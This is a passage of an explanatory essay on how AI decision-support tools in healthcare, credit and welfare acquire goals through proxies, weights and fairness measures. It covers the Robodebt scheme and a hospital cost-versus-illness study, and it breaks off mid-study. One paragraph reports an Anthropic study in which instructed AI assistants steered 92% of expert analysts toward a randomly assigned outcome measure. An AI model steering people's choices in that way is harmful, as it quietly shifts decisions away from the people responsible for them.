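# How AI decision-support tools can serve society's goals, and how regulators can check that they do

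## How a decision-support tool comes to have a goal

A decision-support tool is software that scores, ranks or advises on cases that a person or an organisation then decides. Hospitals use such tools to pick patients for extra care, lenders to judge loan applicants, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate. The organisation that uses the tool is its deployer, and the organisation that built it is its developer. These are often different organisations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that many public authorities lack the data or staff to build their own tools and buy from a vendor instead.

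Current uses range from public medicine to consumer credit. ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026) reports that NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to adopt, has recommended CaRi-Heart, a tool that identifies a raised risk of heart attack up to ten years ahead. *Increasing access to care through digital health for the Medicaid population* describes how the American hospital group OSF HealthCare uses a score to guide patients with chronic illnesses into one of three care programmes. In consumer credit, Liu and colleagues cite Upstart, which uses machine learning to predict a loan applicant's ability to pay.

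People based decisions on predictions long before computers. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace the practice to 1693, when the astronomer Edmund Halley turned parish records from Breslau into a table of survival by age. He used the table to price life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. The English crown had been charging everyone fourteen times the yearly payout, which was too little for the young and too much for the old. Halley had an advantage over most people who build such tools today, because the parish records listed deaths, and death was exactly what the payments depended on. A hospital that wants to help the patients who need it most has no record of need, so somebody has to choose something it does record as a substitute. That choice does a lot to determine what the tool is for in practice.

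### From a funding scheme to a phone call

Northern Health, the main provider of acute hospital care in Melbourne's outer north, runs a programme for patients who are likely to keep returning to hospital. *Implementation of a peer health navigator program* (Jessup, Stockman and colleagues, 2026) describes it in enough detail to follow each step from the public goal to the individual patient.

The health department of the state of Victoria set up a capitated funding scheme (one that pays a set amount per patient rather than per treatment) for people with chronic and complex illnesses. The department wanted to give hospitals a reason to support these people at home, and so reduce admissions that better care could have avoided. The *intended goal* is the result wanted in the world, in this case fewer avoidable admissions. A government department chose the goal here, but elsewhere a legislature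 or a company does, and some laws require the provider to write down what its system is for. There are often two goals. *Managing high-risk patients* describes a programme at Massachusetts General Hospital that set out both to improve care for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, and to save Medicare money. One list of patients serves both goals only if the people whose care can improve are also the people whose care can get cheaper.

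A computer cannot work from a goal of this sort until someone names a quantity that would settle whom to enrol if the hospital knew it in advance for each patient. This quantity is the *intended outcome*. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, calls it the "ideal target" and advises developers to spell it out before they work with any data. In Melbourne it would be something like the number of avoidable admissions a patient will have without extra help. Hospital databases do not usually record that number, but they do record admissions, so the developers built their algorithm to estimate the probability that a patient will have three or more admissions in the next twelve months. The recorded quantity that developers train a tool to predict is the *target variable*, or label. Here it is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for something that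 nobody can observe directly. It matches the intended outcome only loosely. A patient with advanced kidney disease may have four admissions that no amount of support could prevent, and the target variable includes all four.

Developers usually make this choice, using whatever data the organisation already holds. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they mostly started from the data, trying a candidate target and replacing it if it performed poorly. The data reflect other people's purposes. Liu and colleagues note that much of what American hospitals record exists to support insurance billing.

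Next the developers need *training data*: records of past patients, each with a set of *features* (the facts available at the time of prediction) and the known value of the target variable. The features in Melbourne include age, unplanned admissions in the past six months, emergency visits in the past three, certain chronic diseases, smoking, and whether the patient lives in a care home. Training means adjusting a formula until its estimates fit what happened to the past patients as closely as possible. If $X$ stands for the features and $Y$ for the target variable (1 if the patient had three or more admissions, 0 if not), the finished model gives each new patient a *score*, $\hat{R}(x)$, which estimates

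$$P(Y = 1 \mid X = x).$$

The department's purpose affects this calculation only through the column $Y$. If $Y$ is a poor proxy for avoidable admissions, training will not correct the mismatch.

Outsiders may have trouble finding out even what went into a score. UnitedHealthcare, a large American insurer, selected patients for one of its programmes based on whether they were in the top 5% of spending the year before and on a proprietary score for how likely they were to stay there. *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid*, a study of the selected patients by university researchers, was done without access to any of the score's components.

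A risk score affects who is enrolled only when someone sets a rule for using it. At Northern Health, a patient becomes eligible when $\hat{R}(x) > t$, where $t$ is a *threshold* that the tool's developers derived from a statistical analysis of historical data. A hospital can also enrol patients in order of score until the places run out, so that the threshold depends on the budget. Managers can change a programme's goal by changing this rule, even if the care stays the same. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* describes a US programme that at first defined "high risk" as a chance above 13% of hospital admission or death within six months. From 2017, the programme also selected patients for screening if a "benefit score" estimated a saving of more than $1,200 in Medicare payments.

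Then a person decides. In Melbourne, staff offer eligible patients a place, and the patients may refuse. Some programmes give front-line staff more say. *Implementation of an Interdisciplinary, Team-Based Complex Care Support Health Care Model* describes four clinics where a simple rule listed patients who had five or more emergency visits, or two or more hospital stays, in a year. Primary care doctors then vetted the list. They could leave out patients whose frequent visits were appropriate for their illness and who already had good support, or patients who were declining too fast to benefit. These considerations bear on the intended goal, but a count of visits doesn't include them.

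A Melbourne patient who accepts gets a weekly phone call from a navigator, a lay worker who asks a set of health questions and passes any worrying answers to a nurse or other professional. By the end of October 2024, 650 patients had enrolled. An evaluation summarised by Jessup and colleagues matched enrolled patients with similar ones who had declined, and found about half as many hospital presentations and bed-days among those enrolled. This is encouraging evidence for the phone calls, although people who accept help may differ from people who refuse it in ways the records miss. It is weak evidence for the tool, because both groups were eligible under the algorithm and the comparison cannot show whether a different set of patients would have gained more.

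### Predicting badly and predicting the wrong thing

After a year, the hospital can check the tool's scores against what happened. Suppose the tool scored 1,000 patients, and 100 of them went on to have three or more admissions. It flagged 120 patients, including 60 of those 100. The other 60 flagged patients, who did not have three or more admissions, are *false positives*. The 40 patients who had three or more admissions but whom the tool missed are *false negatives*. Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

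A tool with many errors of this kind predicts its target variable badly. An example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Liu and colleagues report that in external tests it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, while producing alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Sepsis was a sensible target, but the tool predicted it poorly, which researchers could establish by the ordinary method of comparing alerts with diagnoses.

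Now suppose that the tool in the invented example had no false positives or false negatives, and flagged exactly the 100 patients who had three or more admissions. Suppose also that 40 of them had illnesses that would have put them in hospital whatever anyone did, and that 70 of the other 900 patients had one or two admissions each that a weekly call would have prevented. The hospital would then have offered 40 places to people the programme could not keep out of hospital, and none to the 70 people it could have helped to avoid admission.

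Measures of accuracy on the target variable cannot detect this, because they only compare the tool's predictions with the variable's recorded values and do not include the intended outcome. Changing the 40 to 0 or 90 would leave every accuracy figure the same. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this a "label-matching" conception of accuracy and holds it largely responsible for wrongly specified targets going undetected. More data and a better model do not help by themselves, because they only bring the predictions closer to the recorded values. Accuracy is informative about the intended outcome only alongside evidence that the target variable and the intended outcome vary together, and the accuracy test cannot supply that evidence.

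*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a question of *validity*, meaning how closely a model reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. Its example is criminal justice, where developers often train models of reoffending on records of re-arrest, and arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A model may therefore predict re-arrests accurately but crime quite inaccurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed a similar problem in hospital care, where a US tool predicted patients' costs well but their illness much less well.

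Developers know about the problem, but they seem to judge predictive performance more strictly than validity. Several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had a hard cut-off for performance. One decided whether to go ahead with a project by whether the model reached 0.7 on AU-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it (guessing gives 0.5). But the interviewees would often accept a less valid target if it made the model simpler or cheaper to run. Guerdan and colleagues think this is probably because performance comes as a single number, whereas judging validity takes several sorts of evidence. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this habit is, but a developer who works this way will tend to choose targets that are easy to predict, and there is no particular reason to expect those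 to be the closest to the goal.

### Tools that give advice as text

The predictive models described so far have a declared target variable, a column of data that an outsider could in principle identify. A hospital could instead give a patient's notes to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask whether the patient should have a place in the programme. The model would reply with a paragraph of advice, but it has no such target variable. Developers train language models to continue text and then to produce responses that score well with human or automated raters, and neither objective refers to hospital admissions in Melbourne.

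The deployer's instructions partly define the tool's goal, as the target variable does in a predictive model. A manager can change "Which of these patients most need help?" to "Which of these patients are most likely to come back?" in a minute, and the two questions may well produce different lists. Where the instructions leave "need" undefined, the advice depends on associations the model learned in training, which the hospital did not choose and cannot easily inspect. The goal is therefore shaped both by whoever wrote the instructions and by the developer of a general-purpose model, who has probably never heard of the programme.

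An experiment on code writing suggests how much the wording of a request can matter. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked eleven language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the code for predictive tools in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each case the right quantity to estimate was how a person would fare without any intervention. When the request gave no guidance about what to estimate, the newer models wrote code that estimated the right quantity in 2% of healthcare responses, 23% of child-welfare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the request named the quantity, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure, they did so in 99–100% of responses. Because the models were writing code, not advising on individual patients, the result applies to text advice only by analogy.

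Instructions to a language model can also set the target of an ordinary predictive model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which researchers instructed expert analysts' AI assistants to favour a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts chose that measure. If that holds outside the study, a line in a prompt could determine what a hospital's risk score predicts without anyone at the hospital discussing it.

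A developer can combine the two designs by training a language model further on recorded outcomes, as researchers have done with outreach workers' case notes to predict housing placements. The model then has a target variable and, like any other predictive model, can predict the wrong thing. The later steps are nearly the same with either design, since someone at the hospital still has to act on the output and a patient still gets a call or does not. But when the advice comes only as text, the hospital cannot count false positives until someone decides what would make a recommendation wrong.

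## Deciding what the goal should be

The Melbourne tool was designed to reduce avoidable admissions, a goal the Victorian health department had already chosen. The department could instead have chosen to help the sickest patients first, to help the poorest first, or to save as much money as possible. Each of these goals would have put different people on the list.

Four considerations bear on whether a goal is the right one. The first is legal authority, since a public agency may pursue only the purposes that the law gives it, by methods that the law allows. The others are how much better off people end up, how the gains and mistakes fall on different groups, and whether the people affected accept the goal. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats legitimacy as the conditions under which one party's power over another is morally permissible, and argues that people should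 assess it before they discuss a system's benefits. On that view, a tool may be impermissible even if it would do a great deal of good.

These considerations can conflict. The Life Years from Transplant score was a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. This is sensible if the goal is to get as many years of life as possible from each kidney, but it favours the young over older people who may need a kidney just as badly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) adds that the score would give patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant.

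The American rules for the first Covid-19 vaccines put healthcare workers near the front, partly because of their risk but also, as Wang and colleagues see it, as a just reward for months of dangerous work. This traded some welfare for that reward, since a goal of saving the most lives would have ranked people by their risk of dying from the disease. Many people would not consider the choice a mistake, but someone who cares only about the number of deaths would have to.

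How strong a justification a goal needs depends on the decision. Wang and colleagues ask for a stronger justification when the decision-maker is a government rather than a private firm, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention rather than granting an opportunity such as a university place. A travel agency that predicts who might like a holiday needs little justification for its goal.

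### The deployer's goals and everyone else's

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of AI alignment that people often confuse. An AI system is "aligned" if it pursues the goals it should. *Direct alignment* means that its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on anyone else. *Social alignment* means that its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everybody affected.

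In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a tool to screen job applications and leaves out race because he wants to avoid racial bias. The tool infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. In another example, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. It succeeds but also makes politics more polarised, and Mark carries on regardless. He got what he wanted but harmed other people, so social alignment failed. In a variant of this example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Direct alignment has then failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

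The software is identical in both versions, so an outsider cannot tell which failure has occurred by examining it alone, but the two failures need different remedies. A dismayed deployer needs better engineering or a better target variable, while a contented one needs a reason to change course, such as a law, a tax or public pressure. Wang and colleagues mention police who may want to maximise speeding tickets when society wants safer roads. A tool that found the best places to hand out tickets would serve the police's goal but might not make the roads safer.

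Korinek and Balwit describe the harm in Mark's case as an *externality*, an effect on people who have not agreed to it and are not compensated for it. They ask operators to strike the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose, rather than to eliminate externalities. They define that balance using a benchmark from welfare economics, in which society has a complete ranking of every option the system might face and builds and runs the system itself. Social alignment would then be no harder than direct alignment, since society would be the operator.

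Economists write such a ranking as a *social welfare function*, a formula that scores each option by how good it is for society. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, ranks options only by how well off the worst-off person would be. An intermediate function adds up benefits but gives more weight to those of some groups.

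### A small example with weights

Suppose that a hospital has $K$ places in a programme. Let $b_i$ be the benefit to patient $i$ of getting a place, let $x_i$ be 1 if the patient gets one and 0 if not, and let $w_{g(i)}$ be the weight on the group to which the patient belongs. The hospital then chooses the $x_i$ to maximise

$$W = \sum_i w_{g(i)}\, b_i\, x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le K.$$

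The solution is to multiply each patient's benefit by the weight of their group, rank patients by the result and fill the places from the top. Rambachan and co-authors base their model of how to regulate algorithms on a welfare function with group weights.

In an invented example, a hospital programme has two places for four patients. Each patient's benefit is the number of hospital days the programme would save them over a year. Patients A and B have a regular doctor, and patients C and D do not. The hospital keeps the weight at 1 for patients with a doctor and considers three weights for those without.

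| Patient | Regular doctor | Days saved | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 1.5 | Score, weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | no | 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 21 |
| D | no | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| **Selected** | | | A and B | A and C | C and D |
| **Total days saved** | | | 18 | 17 | 11 |

With equal weights, the places go to A and B. Once the weight on patients without a doctor passes 8/7, or about 1.14, C replaces B, which reduces the total days saved by one. Once it passes 2.5, D also replaces A, and the total falls to 11. Every column uses the same predictions, and even perfect predictions would not help the hospital choose between the columns, because the columns differ only in how much a day saved for one group is worth compared with a day saved for the other. A hospital that leaves the weights out of its formula has set them all to 1,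 and it needs to justify that choice as much as it would a weight of 1.5.

A Rawlsian function instead requires information about how each patient would fare without help. If D would spend 30 days in hospital without the programme and nobody else would spend more than 25, D comes first, even though the programme would save D only four days.

### Why a complete ranking is out of reach

To use a formula like this for every decision, a society would have to agree on the weights, but there is no reliable way to turn people's differing opinions into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit cite a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three members of a panel rank three possible goals for the programme: fewest admissions, lowest spending, and sickest patients first. One member ranks them in that order. Another prefers lowest spending, then sickest first, then fewest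 admissions. The last prefers sickest first, then fewest admissions, then lowest spending. By two votes to one, the panel prefers fewest admissions to lowest spending, lowest spending to sickest first, and sickest first to fewest admissions. Whichever goal it adopts, a majority would rather have another. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, and given a few modest conditions, no method of combining individual rankings is sure to give a consistent result unless it lets one person dictate it.

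Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*, a ranking with gaps. People may agree that option A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. Korinek and Balwit define a system as socially aligned if its choices fit the comparisons that people generally agree on. They count "near-universal" agreement as enough, so a few dissenters cannot block a rule against discrimination. Legal rights are a familiar way to write down a partial ordering, because they settle some questions and leave the rest open.

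Suppose everyone agrees that, of the four patients, the one in each group who would gain more should come first. Then B can get a place only if A does, and D only if C does. This rules out three of the six possible pairs (A and D, B and C, B and D). The three pairs in the table remain, and agreeing on the order within each group cannot settle which of them to choose.

This is a serious limitation for decision-support tools, since the disputed cases are usually the ones near the threshold. Korinek and Balwit accept that in some areas society may want to leave operators free to choose, and that in others any choice will be contentious until some process of government settles it. They do not say how close to universal the agreement must be, and a large majority could agree to treat a minority badly. A partial ordering seems most trustworthy as a list of things a tool must not do.

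### Fairness measures that exclude each other

Requiring the tool to be equally accurate for every group may not spare a deployer from choosing weights. Equal accuracy can be measured in several ways, and a tool generally cannot satisfy all of them at once.

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to reoffend, and the *base rate*, the share who do reoffend, is 50% in one group of 1,000 people and 20% in another of the same size. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend, and 75% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 75% of everyone it flags, so it flags 400 people in total, including 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 20%. In the second group, it flags 120 of the 200 who reoffend, so it flags 160 people in total, including 40 of the 800 who do not reoffend, or 5%. People who do not reoffend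 are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

The general relation is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR},$$

where $p$ is the base rate, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags, PPV is the share of flagged people who do reoffend, and TPR is the share of reoffenders whom it catches. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups and $p$ differs, FPR has to differ too, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

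This arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate defendants' risk. Critics pointed to its unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants. As Wang and colleagues explain, the gap was unavoidable once the tool gave priority to other measures of fairness, such as making a given score mean the same risk in each group. They think each measure captures something that matters morally, so nobody can settle the dispute by declaring one correct. Choosing a fairness measure is therefore part of choosing the goal, and it determines who bears the tool's mistakes. More data will not remove the need to choose as long as base rates differ between groups and the tool makes errors.

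### The case against choosing rules by accuracy

Wang and colleagues go further and object to a whole way of making rules. They use the term *predictive optimisation* for making decisions about individuals based on machine-learned predictions of their futures. A university, for example, could choose students in any of three ways. It could write a rule that admits everyone with a certain test score and at least one extracurricular activity. It could train a model to imitate its admissions officers' past decisions, whatever mixture of reasons the officers had. Or it could train a model to predict applicants' first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Only the third is predictive optimisation, where nobody writes the admissions rule and the university uses whatever formula best predicts grades.

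People who write a rule by hand have to argue about what should count, and how much. With predictive optimisation, most of that argument is reduced to choosing a target variable, and the rest looks like a technical matter of fitting the data. Wang and colleagues argue that deciding what to predict, how to use the prediction, and how to weigh false positives against false negatives still involves political choices, even though the method "seems to remove politics from policymaking". They add that developers often make these choices, and that agencies buying a tool frequently do not realise they are handing over policy decisions.

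They illustrate this with an imaginary American state that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to teenagers whose predicted risk of an accident is low. Teenagers' home addresses and family wealth turn out to predict accidents well, so the state refuses licences to many teenagers from poorer neighbourhoods. This rule takes effect without any legislator having to propose it openly and defend it.

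To see how common the problems are, the team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidate examples of predictive optimisation, and studied eight consequential ones closely, including the hiring platform HireVue, the lender Upstart and COMPAS. They checked each against seven objections, including poorly chosen targets, limits on how well anyone can predict social outcomes, and the difficulty of appealing against a decision. They report at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, and conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show otherwise. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) write that these concerns cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms".

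The review is good evidence that the objections recur, but weaker evidence of how much harm the faults cause. For many of the 56 combinations, the evidence is partial and comes from similar tools or the team's own reasoning, sometimes because developers disclose so little. There is also no matching review of how officials made these decisions before the tools arrived, and a tool with all seven faults could still make better decisions than the officials it replaced.

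Probably the best reply is that human decision-makers also pursue goals, and usually nobody has written them down. A loan officer who turns down an applicant may have been influenced by the applicant's income, manner and accent, and by the officer's own bad mood, without knowing how much each mattered. Korinek and Balwit remark that it was harder to establish whether lending was unbiased when loan officers made the decisions than it is with algorithms. An outsider with access to a tool can check which variable it is designed to predict, change an input to see how the output changes, or compare thousands of scores with later outcomes. This kind of access made it possible to discover that a hospital tool predicted cost instead of illness.

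Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that formal rules make discrimination easier to see, as in the controversy over COMPAS. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* suggests a way to keep this advantage. If a tool predicts how a person would fare under each available decision, people with different values can cite the same prediction in public argument, whereas a prediction with a value judgement built in cannot settle their disagreement.

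The reply works only if outsiders can see the objective, and often they cannot. The public has no access to COMPAS's model or data, and Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight tools they examined gave people a satisfactory way to contest a decision. The reply also gives no reason to prefer a written objective to handwritten rules, which are just as open to inspection. People could read and remember the vaccine rules, work out when their turn would come, and argue about whether teachers should go before pensioners. The case for a written objective is therefore strong when the alternative is unrecorded discretion, but fairly weak when it is a published list of categories. Still, well-organised groups can lobby their way onto such a list, and officials rarely test whether its categories achieve anything.

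### Robodebt

Even a very simple rule can depart from the goal that the law sets and stay in use for years. Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry the government set up in 2022, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The goal was lawful, since a government may recover overpayments, but the scheme used a faulty method to decide who had been overpaid.

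Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme took the tax office's figure for the year, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and reports this truthfully. She receives the full $500 each time, or $6,500 in all, and owes nothing. But the scheme averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50. The government would therefore demand $5,850 from her, as if it had overpaid her by $450 in each of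 the 13 fortnights.

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year, but people often claim benefits because their income is not steady. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, notes that averaging is especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The same flaw made the scheme legally defective. As LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains, Centrelink, the benefits agency, had to be satisfied that a person had been wrongly paid in a particular past fortnight, and a yearly average cannot show that. The scheme also in effect shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe the money.

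The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. In a Federal Court class action, the government conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaged tax data. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that the government had by then withdrawn about A$1.76 billion in debts and promised to refund about A$751 million it had collected. In 2021 Justice Murphy approved a further A$112 million for those affected. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* reports that the court also declared decisions relying solely on averaging invalid, subject to certain circumstances. The judge thought the problem with irregular earnings "should have been obvious"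 to the ministers and senior public servants in charge, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme did not produce accurate results or comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. Evidence from the inquiry led to the class action being reopened, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. This brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion by the government's count. The National Anti-Corruption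 Commission investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and published its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* in 2026. Australia now plans rules on automated decisions.

Robodebt illustrates both the value and the limits of written objectives. Anyone with a year of irregular payslips could have found the mistake with a calculator, and because the same rule had produced all the debts, one court declaration could deal with a huge number of them. Hundreds of thousands of separate errors by individual officials would have been much harder to put right. But the scheme ran for more than four years even though its mistake was easy to find. The Independent reports that the inquiry revealed officials had pressed ahead despite knowing that the scheme was unlawful. They had also promoted it as a way to recover A$1.7 billion. If managers judge such a scheme by the value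 of the debts it raises, the false $5,850 in the example looks like a success.

### Asking the public

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consult the main advocacy bodies before it carries out projects that modify the social security system. People who worked irregular hours, or who advised them, would surely have spotted the problem with averaging. There are several ways to consult people, but little evidence on how they affect a tool's design.

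The most open way to decide the goal is public deliberation, in which people argue about a rule before or while officials settle it. The vaccine rollout involved some of this. Officials were still debating and defining the later categories while the first groups were being vaccinated, and the categories were simple enough for everyone to join the debate. Wang and colleagues credit this with making the rules more legitimate, though they do not trace any particular change in the categories to what the public said.

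A stakeholder panel is a more organised version, in which the project team consults selected people from the groups that the tool will affect. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) propose a procedure for this in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, written at the Alan Turing Institute for the Council of Europe. The team identifies whom the system could affect, reflects on how its own background shapes its view of them, decides what it wants from the consultation, picks a method, and returns to the affected people during the project. It uses a preliminary risk analysis to judge how much consultation is proportionate. The plan is careful, but the paper does not test it. The project team also controls much of the process, including the purpose of the consultation, and a team that has already chosen a target variable has an incentive to ask only about less important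 matters.

*Preference models* would replace the meeting with software. In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) suggest that regulators use a separate AI model for each stakeholder group to learn the group's preferences from what its members enter in an app. A further step would combine these preferences into a recommendation, which a human regulator could reject. They prefer this to asking a single large language model, because the reasons such a model gives may have had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

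An example from Hofweber and colleagues shows why people must still choose the values the method uses. A region has to decide whether to build several polluting power plants in one neighbourhood or spread them across many. A majority vote puts them all in one place, since most people live somewhere else. If the votes of those who would suffer most count for more, the plants may end up spread out. Somebody has to choose between these ways of counting, just as somebody had to choose the weights for the four patients. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it an advantage that the choice would be explicit. They also say that nobody has yet built such a system for regulation, so there is no record of whether it works.

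The clearest changes of course that Wang and colleagues describe are cancellations. The kidney proposal failed partly because of the incentives it would have created and partly because the score would have put two patients in the wrong order about 32% of the time. Oregon dropped a tool for screening reports of child neglect and abuse after critics, rather than a panel, published evidence of racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Wang and colleagues don't describe affected people choosing a better target variable or new weights in either case. This fits Korinek and Balwit's account quite well, because people who disagree about what a tool should do can still agree that a particular design is unacceptable. The two cases don't show whether consultation can do the harder job of choosing among the designs that remain.

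## Choosing the outcome the tool predicts

Once a hospital has settled its goals and weights, a developer has to pick a target variable from what the hospital records, such as diagnoses, laboratory results, bills, admissions and missed appointments. Each of these reflects both how ill a patient is and other things, such as whether the patient could get time off work to see a doctor.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this choice as a *measurement model*, a set of assumptions about how a recorded quantity relates to an unrecorded one. Every predictive tool has one, although developers often leave it implicit. A developer who trains a tool on cost and presents the output as need has assumed that cost is a close enough substitute for need.

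Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with concepts like intelligence. They judge a measure by its *construct validity*, meaning how well it captures the concept. A good measure should look sensible to people who know the subject, cover the main parts of the concept, agree with other measures of it, and not respond to unrelated things. Length of hospital stay is a poor measure of illness by the last criterion. A data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues for *Measurement as Bricolage* pointed out that people can spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff.

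### How an error in the proxy reverses a ranking

Let $Y^*_i$ be the intended outcome for person $i$, and let $Y_i$ be the proxy. Then

$$Y_i = Y^*_i + e_i, \qquad e_i = \delta_{g(i)} + u_i,$$

where $\delta_{g(i)}$ is the average error for the group to which the person belongs, and $u_i$ is random noise that averages zero whatever the person's features. A tool trained on $Y$ estimates

$$E[Y \mid X=x] = E[Y^* \mid X=x] + E[e \mid X=x].$$

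The noise averages out if there are enough records. The group error does not, however many records the developer adds. If $\delta$ is the same for every group, it raises or lowers all the scores together and nobody changes place. If it differs between groups, it can change the order. When person $i$ has the greater need, the proxy still puts person $j$ first if

$$e_j - e_i > Y^*_i - Y^*_j.$$

The order reverses when the difference in errors is larger than the difference in need. If two people have equal need, any difference in errors determines who comes first.

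Helen, Ruth and Martin are invented patients. Helen and Ruth have the same illnesses and each need $12,000 of care next year. Martin is less ill and needs $10,000. Ruth lives far from the clinic and works shifts, so she misses appointments and her recorded spending is low. The tool predicts next year's spending as $2,000 plus 80% of last year's.

| Patient | Care needed next year | Spending last year | Predicted spending | Error |
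|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | $12,000 | $12,500 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Martin | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Ruth | $12,000 | $7,500 | $8,000 | −$4,000 |

If the programme has two places, they go to Helen and Martin. Ruth needs $2,000 more care than Martin, but her predicted spending is $4,000 below her need, while his matches his need. She would have kept her place if the shortfall had been less than $2,000. Suppose that next year she misses appointments again and spends exactly $8,000, as the tool predicted. An accuracy test will count that prediction as a success.

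Leaving a person's group out of the features doesn't prevent this. The only information about Ruth in the formula above is her past spending, which already contains the error.

### The health-cost study

The best-known evidence that this happens on a large scale comes from Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined a commercial tool that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers rarely get to study such a tool closely, but a large academic hospital gave the team the tool's inputs, scores and training objective, along with the patients' later health records.

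The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At this hospital, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the care programme. Primary care doctors considered whether to enrol other patients above the 55th percentile.

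The sample consisted of insured patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call a score *calibrated* across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, and this score was very nearly calibrated for cost.

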